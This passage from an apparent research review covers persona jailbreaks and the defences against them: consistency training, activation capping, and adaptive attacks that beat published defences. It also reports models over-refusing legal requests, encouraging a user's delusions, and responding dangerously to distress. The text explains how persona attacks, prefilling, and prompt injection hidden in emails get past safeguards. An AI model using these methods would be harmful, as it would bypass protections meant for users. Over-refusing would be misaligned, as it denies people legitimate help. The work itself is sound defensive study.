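The persona's position in the prompt could matter a great deal, judging by a related experiment. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, used four kinds of consistency training to teach Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to ignore hints about multiple-choice questions, such as a user saying which answer they believe is right. During training, the hint always came before the question. One method, which matches the model's internal activations, removed 82% of Llama's hint-following errors when the hint came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. (This comparison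 used only hints that had been about equally persuasive in both places.) A method based on rewards depended much less on position. None of the four methods is the same as the persona defence, and following a hint is different from answering a harmful request. But an attacker can easily move the persona within the prompt, so the test should vary its position.

### Should a persona ever affect a refusal?

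In the lay summary of *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li and colleagues argue that a request's harmful intent stays the same whatever role the model plays. They compare the model to a responsible person who will not help build a bomb, however someone asks. The argument is convincing for a request like that, because a fictional trickster's willingness to explain bombs has no bearing on whether explaining them is safe.

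Other rules are meant to depend on context. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, treats a request to speak like a realistic pirate as permission to swear, which the model otherwise avoids. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model should keep to hard safety boundaries when a user asks for help with a bomb, but it should generally go along with a user who asks for insulting jokes about themselves. A persona defence that treated fixed and context-dependent rules alike would make a model dull to talk to without making it much safer.

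Professional roles are harder because they can change whether a request is harmful. A question about lethal doses of a medicine is routine in a hospital's drug-safety tool but worrying in a companion app for teenagers. If the company running the tool tells the model to act as a clinical pharmacist, that persona is evidence about who is probably asking. The formula avoids this problem by assuming the request is already known to be harmful. In practice, the model has to judge that from the prompt, and the persona may help it do so.

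The source of a persona can help a model decide how much to trust it, because a company can check who uses its product before it writes a system prompt, whereas anyone can claim a profession in a user message. A sensible policy might let a verified deployment change how a model handles ambiguous requests but let no persona unlock the most dangerous ones. Li and colleagues trained only with personas in the user message, so their results do not show whether a model can learn to treat the two sources differently.

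Consistency training alone may not teach a model when to follow a persona and when to ignore it. Gupta and colleagues also tested their models on hints that pointed to the correct answer, and these lost about as much influence as misleading ones. The models had learned to give hints less weight, but not to recognise when a hint was worth following. They point out that ignoring the hint is the easiest way to minimise every loss they tested. Training the persona defence on harmful requests similarly rewards ignoring the persona, and fine-tuning on harmless requests in character only partly counteracts this.

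Roles can also make models refuse too much, even without special training. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked small models to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. When the English prompt began with the user claiming to be legal counsel at a national supreme court, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Qwen3 8B refused only 0.2% of the paragraphs with or without the claim. On a separate set of harmless questions, two other models refused more often after a claim of legal authority than after an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions.

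These tests used the same version of Llama as the persona defence, but the role described the user, not a character for the model to play. Training this model to ignore roles could help lawyers if it removed the extra refusals. But training on attack personas could also make the model even more likely to refuse requests that mention any role, which would hurt lawyers. The consistency loss applies to harmful requests, and the legal requests were harmless, so it is unclear which effect the training would have on them. Repeating the legal test before and after the persona training would measure the effect directly.

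## Keeping a model's internal state near its default character

Consistency training works on what a model writes with and without a persona. Lu and colleagues instead measured how a persona changes the model's internal state, and corrected that state as the model answered. Their correction, called activation capping, roughly halved harmful responses to persona attacks on two open-weight models without noticeably lowering the models' scores on four tests of general ability.

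### Building the Assistant Axis

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. If a model's activations differ consistently between two kinds of behaviour, subtracting the average activation for one from the average for the other gives a direction. Researchers can then measure how far along that direction any new activation lies.

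Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and pirates. They wrote five system prompts for each role and had the model answer 240 questions under each prompt. The questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, invited answers that depend on character. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each response adopted the role fully, partly or not at all, so that failed role-play would not distort the averages. The model also answered the questions as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none.

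Let *r*ₖ be the average activation over all the tokens in the responses that fully adopted role *k*, let *K* be the number of such roles, and let *a* be the same average for the default Assistant. The Assistant Axis is then

axis = *a* − (1/*K*) Σ *r*ₖ

The researchers calculated it separately for each layer of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so the calculation alone does not show that the Assistant Axis means much. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the roles differ most, provides better evidence. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and analyst. The default Assistant lay close to the reviewer end, although the analysis had not used its activations. At each model's middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity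 above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis (1 would mean identical directions).

When the researchers pushed activations towards the Assistant end of this direction, harmful responses to persona attacks fell substantially. Pushing the other way raised them slightly and made the models more likely to adopt a role's identity in place of their own. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after the push away from the Assistant it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

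### A rule that acts below a threshold

A constant push changes every response, including harmless ones, and Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, a summary of the research, warns that this could damage a model's abilities. Activation capping changes an activation only when it lies too far from the Assistant end:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection (how far *h* lies along the axis), and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, so the rule adds 6*v* and raises the projection to 10. The rule doesn't change the activation in any direction perpendicular to the axis, which may be why a capped model can still follow the topic and even keep playing a character.

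"Capping" is a slightly confusing name for a rule that sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) adapts the method to stop models from gaming the tasks they are scored on. It calls a minimum a "floor" and uses "cap" only for a maximum.

Lu and colleagues chose the threshold by collecting the projections of 912,000 responses and testing four percentiles of the distribution. The 25th percentile best balanced preventing harm with preserving ability. It was also close to the default Assistant's average projection, so many ordinary activations must fall a little below it, and the cap probably makes small changes to harmless responses too. Anthropic, however, describes capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave their normal range.

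The researchers had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They chose eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama, all in the middle to later part of each model, and applied the cap at every token. They report no capping results for Gemma.

### The test on 1,100 persona prompts

The test reused the 1,100 persona-question pairs from the 2023 persona-modulation study, with the persona in the system prompt. Without a cap, the personas raised the rate of harmful responses from at most 4.5% to at least 65.3% on every model.

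DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses using nine labels. Two were for refusals. Others separated on-topic responses that gave no useful information from those that gave almost enough, or enough, information for a person to act on. The judge received at most the first 512 tokens of each response and was instructed to choose "almost enough" when in doubt. The harmful rate therefore depends on whether that label counts as harmful, which Lu and colleagues do not specify.

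*Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives the rates for each model:

| Model | Layers capped | Harmful with persona, no cap | Harmful with persona and cap | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46–53 of 64 | 83% | 41% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56–71 of 80 | 65% | 33% | 49% |

Lu and colleagues describe the reduction as nearly 60%, while Anthropic puts it at roughly 50%, and neither explains the difference. A 60% reduction would have left Qwen at about 33% and Llama at about 26%. The rates in the table fit Anthropic's figure better, so "about half" is the safer description.

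On Qwen, the cap prevented about 460 harmful responses out of 1,100, far more than chance could explain, but about 450 remained. The cap removed only about half of the harm that the personas added, and the capped models were still many times more likely to respond harmfully with a persona than without one. Judging by the table, the highest uncapped rate, 88.5%, probably belonged to Gemma, which has no capping result.

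The reduction may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on the jailbreak prompts and the ability tests. They do not report a final test on attack prompts that were not used to make that choice. With 1,100 prompts and a limited number of settings to choose from, this probably did not inflate the result much, but it could have favoured settings that suit this particular collection of personas.

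The ability tests were 541 instruction-following problems from IFEval, 1,400 general-knowledge questions from MMLU Pro, 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8k, and 171 emotional-intelligence problems from EQ-Bench. The capped models scored about the same as before, and a few scores rose. Qwen's GSM8k score, for example, went from 81% to 83%, which chance could easily explain. The researchers chose the settings by adding up the changes across the four tests, so a gain on one could have offset a loss on another.

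None of the four tests measures over-refusal or includes harmless role-play. This omission is serious because the cap pulls the model away from bards and pirates and towards consultants. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a specific authorial voice move models away from the Assistant end, so the cap would probably affect ordinary creative writing. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research, notes that any side effects on the model's character remain unclear. Running the capped models through the harmless role-play tests used for other persona defences would be an easy way to check.

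### The insider-trading conversation

In one conversation with Qwen, the defence succeeded without stopping the role-play. The user's first message told the model to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading. Without the cap, Qwen's projection dropped as soon as it took the role, and it answered a series of unethical requests.

The projection then changed with the kind of question. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, which required the model to invent a life story, and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough explanations, it returned to the Assistant's usual range. The user then asked about getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

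This fits a broader analysis of 15,000 user messages per model, in which the content of the latest message predicted the model's position on the axis quite well but predicted the change from the previous position poorly. A persona in the first message may therefore weaken when the user moves on to practical questions, and an attacker could try to restore it by asking the character about itself.

The researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap in place. Qwen still accepted the role of information broker, but it steered the requests towards ethical alternatives or refused them, and gave no harmful information.

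A role-play test has to score whether the model takes the role separately from whether it gives harmful help. A tester who recorded only the first would have counted both conversations as successful attacks and concluded that the cap did nothing. They would also have given a perfect score to a defence that made the model refuse every character, including harmless ones.

Counting only refusals would also have underestimated the defence. When the researchers pushed models towards the Assistant without the cap, harmful responses fell a lot, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Most of the time, the models answered a safer version of the question. When Llama was told to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. For the whimsical personas found by automated search, counting refusals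 instead made the attack look much more harmful than it was.

A redirected answer still needs careful judging. When the researchers steered Qwen towards the Assistant and asked it, in the role of a human trafficker, how it identified targets, its answer looked like ordinary recruitment advice but still mentioned identifying people who might be vulnerable. A judge that rewarded a change of tone could easily have missed this.

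The cap also helped in conversations without an attack persona. Without the cap, Qwen had encouraged a simulated user's delusions about awakening an AI, and Llama had responded dangerously to a simulated user in severe distress. With it, Qwen was more measured, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested that the user seek support from other people. These cases suggest that the cap does more than block the 2023 prompts, but they are individual conversations. The replays also reused the user's original messages, so they don't show whether a real user would have pushed back against the new responses.

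### What an internal measurement adds

Lu and colleagues offer evidence that attack personas make harmful responses more likely by moving the model away from its default character, and that moving it back makes such responses less likely. This evidence helps explain why a model refuses, which a refusal count doesn't show.

They tested the link between position and harm in two-turn conversations. The model first answered an unrelated question while playing one of the 275 roles, then received one of 440 harmful questions. Its position in the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful responses in the second, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful responses. Far from that end, the rate depended heavily on the role. For example, the demon role produced more harmful responses than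 the angel role, although both were about equally far from the Assistant.

Distance from the Assistant therefore seems to give a model more opportunity to cause harm, but it doesn't measure the harm itself. A model can also give harmful help when its position on the axis is normal. Qwen still answered the fake-passport question in half of the runs after its projection had returned to the normal range.

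The capping experiment is stronger evidence about cause than the correlation, because the prompt stays the same and only the internal state changes. A control that altered the activations by the same amount in a random direction would make it stronger, since any disturbance might make a model worse at following an elaborate persona. The steady scores on the ability tests and the opposite effects of pushing in opposite directions make this explanation less likely, but they don't measure how much disturbance alone contributes. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which builds a similar axis between an assistant and its personas, uses a similar control. It estimates how far random internal features would move the model along the axis just because they point partly in the same direction, so that researchers can subtract this effect.

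The internal readings from the capped conversations add little evidence beyond the transcripts. In the insider-trading conversation, the initial drop in the projection disappeared with the cap. The researchers took these readings at the middle of the model, around layer 32 in Qwen, but the cap acts at layers 46 to 53. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones while the model processes the same text, so the cap could change the readings only by changing what the model wrote. The missing drop therefore mainly confirms that the capped model wrote like the Assistant, which is already clear from the transcript. Readings from the capped layers would have been no better, because the cap itself keeps the projection from dropping there.

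A tester learns most from measuring how far the prompt moves the undefended model along the axis. Suppose a defended model refuses a persona prompt. If the same prompt hardly moves the undefended model, that model may never have adopted the persona, and the refusal is weak evidence about the defence. If the prompt moves the undefended model a long way and produces harmful answers, the defence had a working attack to stop. This check does not depend on how the model words its refusals, but it requires access to the model's activations and must be combined with a judgement of the response.

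A direction more specific to harmful personas might help to distinguish them from harmless ones. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a direction associated with an evil persona in models that researchers had fine-tuned to have one. Successful jailbreaks that matched the persona sharply raised the projection on this direction, while direct requests that failed left it near its baseline. In a model trained to be evil only when the prompt contained a trigger, the rise appeared only with the trigger. But the successful jailbreaks contained a persona and the failed direct requests did not. Comparing successful and failed prompts that all contained a persona would better show whether the projection predicts harm or only detects role-play.

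### Attacks that could get past the cap

The 1,100 prompts were a transferred attack, written years before the cap existed, and Lu and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the capped models. An attacker could search for personas that produce harmful answers while keeping the projection above the threshold. Even without a search, they could try several existing personas on the same request, since between a third and two-fifths of the prompts still worked.

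Tests of other defences that act on internal states give reason for caution. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) tested a defence that detects and corrects signs of a jailbreak in a model's activations, and found that attacks optimised against both the model's refusals and the detector succeeded some of the time. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) steered five models towards or away from various personas, and found that altering the input text lowered its measure of steering reliability by up to 64%. Neither result comes from a test of capping, which uses a different rule.

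*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reports that defences which check activations only while the model reads the prompt cannot detect prefilling, where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's response. The Assistant Axis cap might do better because it also acts on every token of the response. But a prefilled response could begin to comply while still sounding like the Assistant, and the projection might then never fall below the threshold.

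The same difficulty applies to any jailbreak that does not move the model along the axis. Researchers, lawyers and debuggers all lie near the Assistant end, and models often take on such roles while still describing themselves as AI systems. The cap might therefore have little to correct when a harmful request is addressed to a model playing a calm security researcher. The role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote would be a good test because they use professional settings, and it is unknown whether the scenario and closing instructions that caused most of the harm there move a model along the axis.

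The existing data could narrow this down without any new attacks. Lu and colleagues could sort the 1,100 prompts by how far each one moved the uncapped model, then check which ones still worked with the cap. If most of those had barely moved the model, the axis would be missing a kind of attack, and a stricter threshold would probably not help much. If they had moved it a long way, restoring the model's position on the axis would not be enough to restore its behaviour, and the explanation based on the axis would be incomplete. The published results do not include this breakdown.

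It is also unclear how well the method would work on the most capable models. All three models in the study were open-weight and had between 27 and 70 billion parameters. Only Qwen was trained to reason at length before answering, and the researchers switched off its thinking mode. Reasoning might move a model into or out of a role before it writes its response, and the researchers would need to recalculate the axis and the thresholds to test capping on such a model.

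## Attacks rebuilt for each defence

Nobody designed the personas in the preceding tests to defeat the specific defences they faced. A defence may do much worse against an attacker who studies it first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and a related attack called prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

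### Why the order of moves matters

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. If a defence depends on secrecy, a leak of its design can make it fail everywhere it is used. Even an attacker who never sees the design can learn about it from the system's responses.

Let ASR_D(*a*) be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*. If *a*₀ is a static attack and *A* is any larger set of attacks that includes it, then

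max over *a* in *A* of ASR_D(*a*) ≥ ASR_D(*a*₀)

A static test therefore gives only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. It also reverses the usual order of events. Developers of a defence can see a public benchmark before they build anything, whereas in practice a company deploys its defence and attackers respond. Moving second is never a disadvantage:

max over *a* of [min over *D* of ASR_D(*a*)] ≤ min over *D* of [max over *a* of ASR_D(*a*)]

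The attack success rate can depend on whether the attacker or the defender chooses second. Suppose there are two attacks and two defences, and each defence completely blocks a different attack but lets the other succeed every time. A defender who chooses after seeing the attack can always hold the success rate to 0%, while an attacker who chooses after seeing the defence can always raise it to 100%.

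Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can never prove a defence robust, and that the most researchers can show is that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed. They point to a decade of research on image classifiers, in which leading conferences published defences that other researchers regularly broke with variants of simple, known attacks.

### Twelve defences, two kinds of attack

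In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection someone else hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an instruction to transfer fifty dollars, which may be harmless from the user but is an attack when it comes from a document. A defence against prompt injection has to help the model tell whose instructions to follow, while a defence against jailbreaks has to stop it from following some of the user's own instructions.

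The study tested ten of its 12 defences against prompt injections and only two against jailbreaks. Those two were RPO, an automatically optimised defensive prompt, and Circuit Breakers, a training method. The other ten were two prompting methods, two training methods, four filters that screen text for attacks, and two methods that rely on keeping a secret from the attacker.

For each defence, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work from four families: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search guided by a language model, and people. The automated attackers could see the defended system's responses and retry many times. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. The automated search could send up to 800 queries per task. The team checked successful attacks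 by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the scoring system instead of the defence.

For the human part, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 prompt-injection challenges. Each challenge had at least one successful entrant. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

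### Two prompting methods against prompt injection

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are among the defences most similar to a safety instruction, because both change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, much as a self-reminder repeats its warning after the user's message.

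Nasr and colleagues tested both on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar. In the main text, they say that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and their search more than 95% of the time. The detailed results are more varied. Each cell gives the success rate of the static attack, then that of the search:

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
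|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. The rate was only 5% on the same model without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection came from the model. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static attack's success only from 30% to 28%. A static test with an undefended baseline would have shown that Spotlighting did little on Gemini before anyone built a stronger attack.

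The clearest example of an attack too weak to test a defence is the static attack on GPT-5 Mini, which never succeeded, with or without a defence. Its 0% success rate with Spotlighting therefore doesn't show whether Spotlighting helped. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence, so there was a success rate that a defence could lower.

With Spotlighting, the search succeeded on 47% of GPT-5 Mini's tasks, 28 points lower than with no defence. If the tasks are independent, that difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues say the prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model, which fits the results for the other three models but not this one. They expect a larger budget would also produce a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

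The competition produced different results for the same defences. For each defence, the organisers set one task on six model configurations, with and without the defence, and measured the share of submissions that succeeded. With Spotlighting, the success rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7% for Grok 4, but it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and also rose for three other configurations. These rises do not show that Spotlighting makes a model more vulnerable, because participants may have reused what they learned in one challenge on the next. Participants evidently did not need to know how either defence was designed to get past it, since they produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching without knowing that some models might have defences.

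The Spotlighting result also probably concerns the weakest version of the method. Hines and colleagues proposed three versions: placing markers at the start and end of the untrusted text, inserting a marker between all its words, and encoding the whole text. Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as using delimiters, which matches the first version. Hines and colleagues advised against that version, which only halved the success rate of their test attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and warned that an attacker who learned the system prompt could easily defeat it.

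The other two versions did much better in the original paper, where attacks succeeded 0% to 8% of the time. Those tests used 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to reply with a particular keyword. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examined a version with markers spread through the text and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the wording of the attacks. If so, its protection may depend heavily on the form of the attack, which the original test varied very little.

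### An optimised prompt against jailbreaks

RPO is more relevant to personas because it is a defence against jailbreaks. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, used an automated search to find a string of text that makes a model refuse harmful requests when the company running it adds the string to the prompt. If *s* is the string, the search tries to minimise

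L_safe(*a**, *s*), where *a** is the attack in *A* with the lowest L_adv(*a*, *s*)

L_adv is low when the model is likely to give the harmful response, and L_safe is low when it is likely to refuse. The search alternates between picking the most effective available attack and changing the string to stop it. Some attacks also go through a few rounds of optimisation against the current string.

In a workshop version of the RPO paper, Zhou (2024) reports that the RPO string reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4 from 92% to 6%. Zhou and colleagues also reported a 0% success rate on Llama-2 and described the method as resistant to adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues then attacked RPO on HarmBench and reached success rates of 98% with reinforcement learning and 96% with gradient-based optimisation. The success rate against Circuit Breakers was 100%.

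Nasr and colleagues report no undefended baseline for RPO, but their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time with the defence in place, so RPO can have lowered the attack's success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

The earlier fall from 92% to 6% shows that RPO stopped an attack that worked, but it is little evidence of how RPO handles other attacks, however strong the baseline.

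RPO's theory has the same limit. Zhou and colleagues prove that the string cannot increase the success of the attacks used to optimise it, on the same requests:

Diff(*X*, γ(τ), τ) ≥ 0

Here *X* is the set of requests, τ is the attacker, γ(τ) is the defence optimised against that attacker, and Diff is the reduction in attack success. The reduction could be zero, and the attacker is the same in training and testing. Further analysis in the paper covers new requests and unknown attackers, but no general result can guarantee a useful reduction against every attack. RPO's search also had limited computation for generating attacks, and it chose a new worst attack only at intervals because each selection was computationally demanding. Optimising against an attacker therefore did not protect RPO from one that could search longer.

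### What a limited budget changes

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a few days of computing can defeat it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that real attackers have limited resources and choose attacks that are worth the effort. If one model is jailbroken on the first attempt and another on the tenth, the success rate after ten attempts is the same for both, though the second took ten times the effort. They think defenders should aim to make attacks demanding enough to deter realistic attackers, since perfect robustness is not a sensible goal.

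This is a good argument for measuring cost, and *TRACE* (2026) offers a simple way to do so. If *b* is an attacker's average spending per request, then

cost per success = *b* / ASR

robustness index = cost per success with the defence / cost per success without it

An index of 1 means that the defence has not made the attack any harder. If the search had used the same average number of queries with and without Spotlighting, the index would be about 1.0 on Gemini (100/99) and 1.6 on GPT-5 Mini (75/47). The true GPT-5 Mini figure is probably higher, because failed searches tend to use more queries. On Gemini, the median successful search needed 13 queries without a defence and 14 with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. Limiting the attacker's query budget therefore does not make either defence effective on Gemini.

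The amount of computation an attack needs is a less reassuring measure for personas than for attacks that compute heavily. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a gradient-based attack with a method that needs little computation and chooses among eight ready-made templates, four of which use role-play, a persona or a supposed developer mode. They measured the average computation spent per request by the time half of the requests had succeeded. This rose 20-fold for the gradient-based attack between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but only 2.8-fold for the templates. After ten attempts, the templates had succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model.

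Safety training also affected the attacks unevenly. In a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the templates needed about 16% more computation, and their success after ten attempts fell from 86% to 83%. The gradient attack's success rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt any attacks to a particular defence, so the computation actually needed could be lower. They also pooled the templates, so the effect of personas cannot be separated from that of other templates.

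Attack personas can also be reused. If finding one costs *F* and each use costs *c*, the average cost over *m* uses is *F*/*m* + *c*, which approaches *c* as more people share the persona. Making the search more expensive may deter someone who wants one answer, but it does little to stop someone who copies a persona from a forum. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accounts for reuse by estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For some models and kinds of harm, no candidate qualified, and the estimated cost was at least $14,200 with 95% confidence. This estimate assumes the attacker tries a similar pool of candidates, so an attacker with a better source could spend much less.

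Some researchers also doubt that real attackers use the methods in academic papers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges this objection but suggests that attackers could make random changes and keep the best ones. The objection barely applies to the 12-defence study, which used the gradient method only to test RPO and found that ordinary text written by people worked in every competition challenge.

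*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many supposedly real-world attacks would not achieve anything an attacker wants, and that companies could reduce the risk by measures other than making the model robust. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A defence can therefore be worth deploying even if determined attackers can defeat it, as long as its developers do not present a result from a static test as evidence that it stops them.

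The study does not show which of the 12 defences is best, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using it to rank them. They followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks and attacks differ. RPO's 98% and Spotlighting's 99% on Gemini, for example, measure different kinds of failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise finds no basis for a universal ranking of jailbreak defences, because researchers test them with different levels of access and different budgets.

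### Re-evaluations in 2026

Later work supports the main finding but suggests that the gap between static and adaptive results varies widely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. Attacks on three of the defences in the 2025 study, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, succeeded at most 50% of the time on Qwen3-4B, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reported 71%, 95% and 96%.

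The lower rates could reflect weaker attacks, different models or real robustness under those conditions. The comparison also probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had drawn from cases already known to be vulnerable. Running the static attacks on the same 40 would have shown how much of the rise, if any, came from the choice of cases.

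Nasr and colleagues also changed two things at once, because their attacks took account of the defence and had far more attempts than the static ones. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) separates these effects by comparing two methods of selecting an attack, one that takes account of the defence and one that ignores it, with the same budget. With the larger budget, the average risk remaining after the defence on Gemma 3 was 0.57 when selection ignored the defence and 0.87 when selection took account of it. On Gemma 4, it was 0.48 and 0.64. On Qwen 3.8, both figures were about 0.04, and with smaller budgets the method that ignored the defence did slightly better. Taking account of the defence can therefore make attacks much more effective without extra attempts, but it does not always do so.

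*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can recognise a secret it already knows, but harmful advice given in character has no fixed wording to look for, so the result probably does not carry over to personas.

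Researchers who propose defences have started to report adaptive tests, though the tests vary in strength. *DoubtProbe* (2026) ran three automated attacks with 100 harmful goals against the complete defended system, and found that stronger searches could still expose weaknesses. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) used two adaptive attacks, each aimed at one component of the defence, so its good results are weaker evidence about an attacker who targets the whole system.

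*RAISED* (2026) presents a method of training models against prompt injection and tests it with an automated attack that learns from its successes. In most configurations the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper limits its claims to static attacks because a failed optimisation run is not evidence of adaptive robustness, even though the result could have been reported as near-perfect.

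A defence can do poorly against an adaptive attack even if the original researchers made no mistake. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retested several published defences with an attacker who knew them, and describes its results as coming from a harder test, not as corrections to the original papers. RPO's 6% on GPT-4 may be accurate for the attacks that Zhou and colleagues used.

### What carries over to persona defences

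Most of the 12 defences were not designed for personas. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching could do little against an attack persona, because it is usually in the user's own message, which both methods tell the model to trust. Their failure against prompt injection therefore does not predict how often a self-reminder would fail against a persona. The two jailbreak tests did not measure personas separately.

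RPO is the closest comparison for a safety instruction because both add text to the prompt and leave the model unchanged. RPO finds its text by searching for text that resists jailbreaks, and a short handwritten instruction has no obvious advantage over RPO against an attacker with many attempts. Differences between models may matter more, as GPT-5 Mini's results suggest, so a safety instruction could still work better on a model trained to give the system prompt priority.

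Nasr and colleagues argue that training against a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise to new ones, and that in image classification, only training that kept generating new attacks made models meaningfully robust. This may apply to the persona training by Li and colleagues, who appear to have used one fixed set of personas, although their consistency loss may help the model generalise better than Circuit Breakers did.

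Against both that training and activation capping, an adaptive attacker could achieve at least the published success rates on the same requests. The 12-defence study is a good reason to expect higher rates, but not to expect 90%. Its attackers could use any text that worked, while an attacker restricted to personas has fewer options, and the study did not measure how much that restriction would lower the success rate.

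## Timing expert attackers against deployed safeguards

An attack success rate depends on which attacks the tester tried and when the tester stopped. Some testers instead time how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many different harmful requests. They have mostly used this measure on commercial systems, where an attacker faces filters as well as the model's own training.

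*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, explains why universal jailbreaks matter most. A person with no scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and could not recognise the wrong ones. Suppose a project needs ten answers and an attack gets each one 60% of the time. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because it works on nearly every question.

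An effective attack persona could be a universal jailbreak because an attacker can reuse it with other requests. To count as one, it must also produce detailed harmful answers to most questions. The whimsical personas from automated search would not qualify when used alone, because they mainly changed how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refused.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

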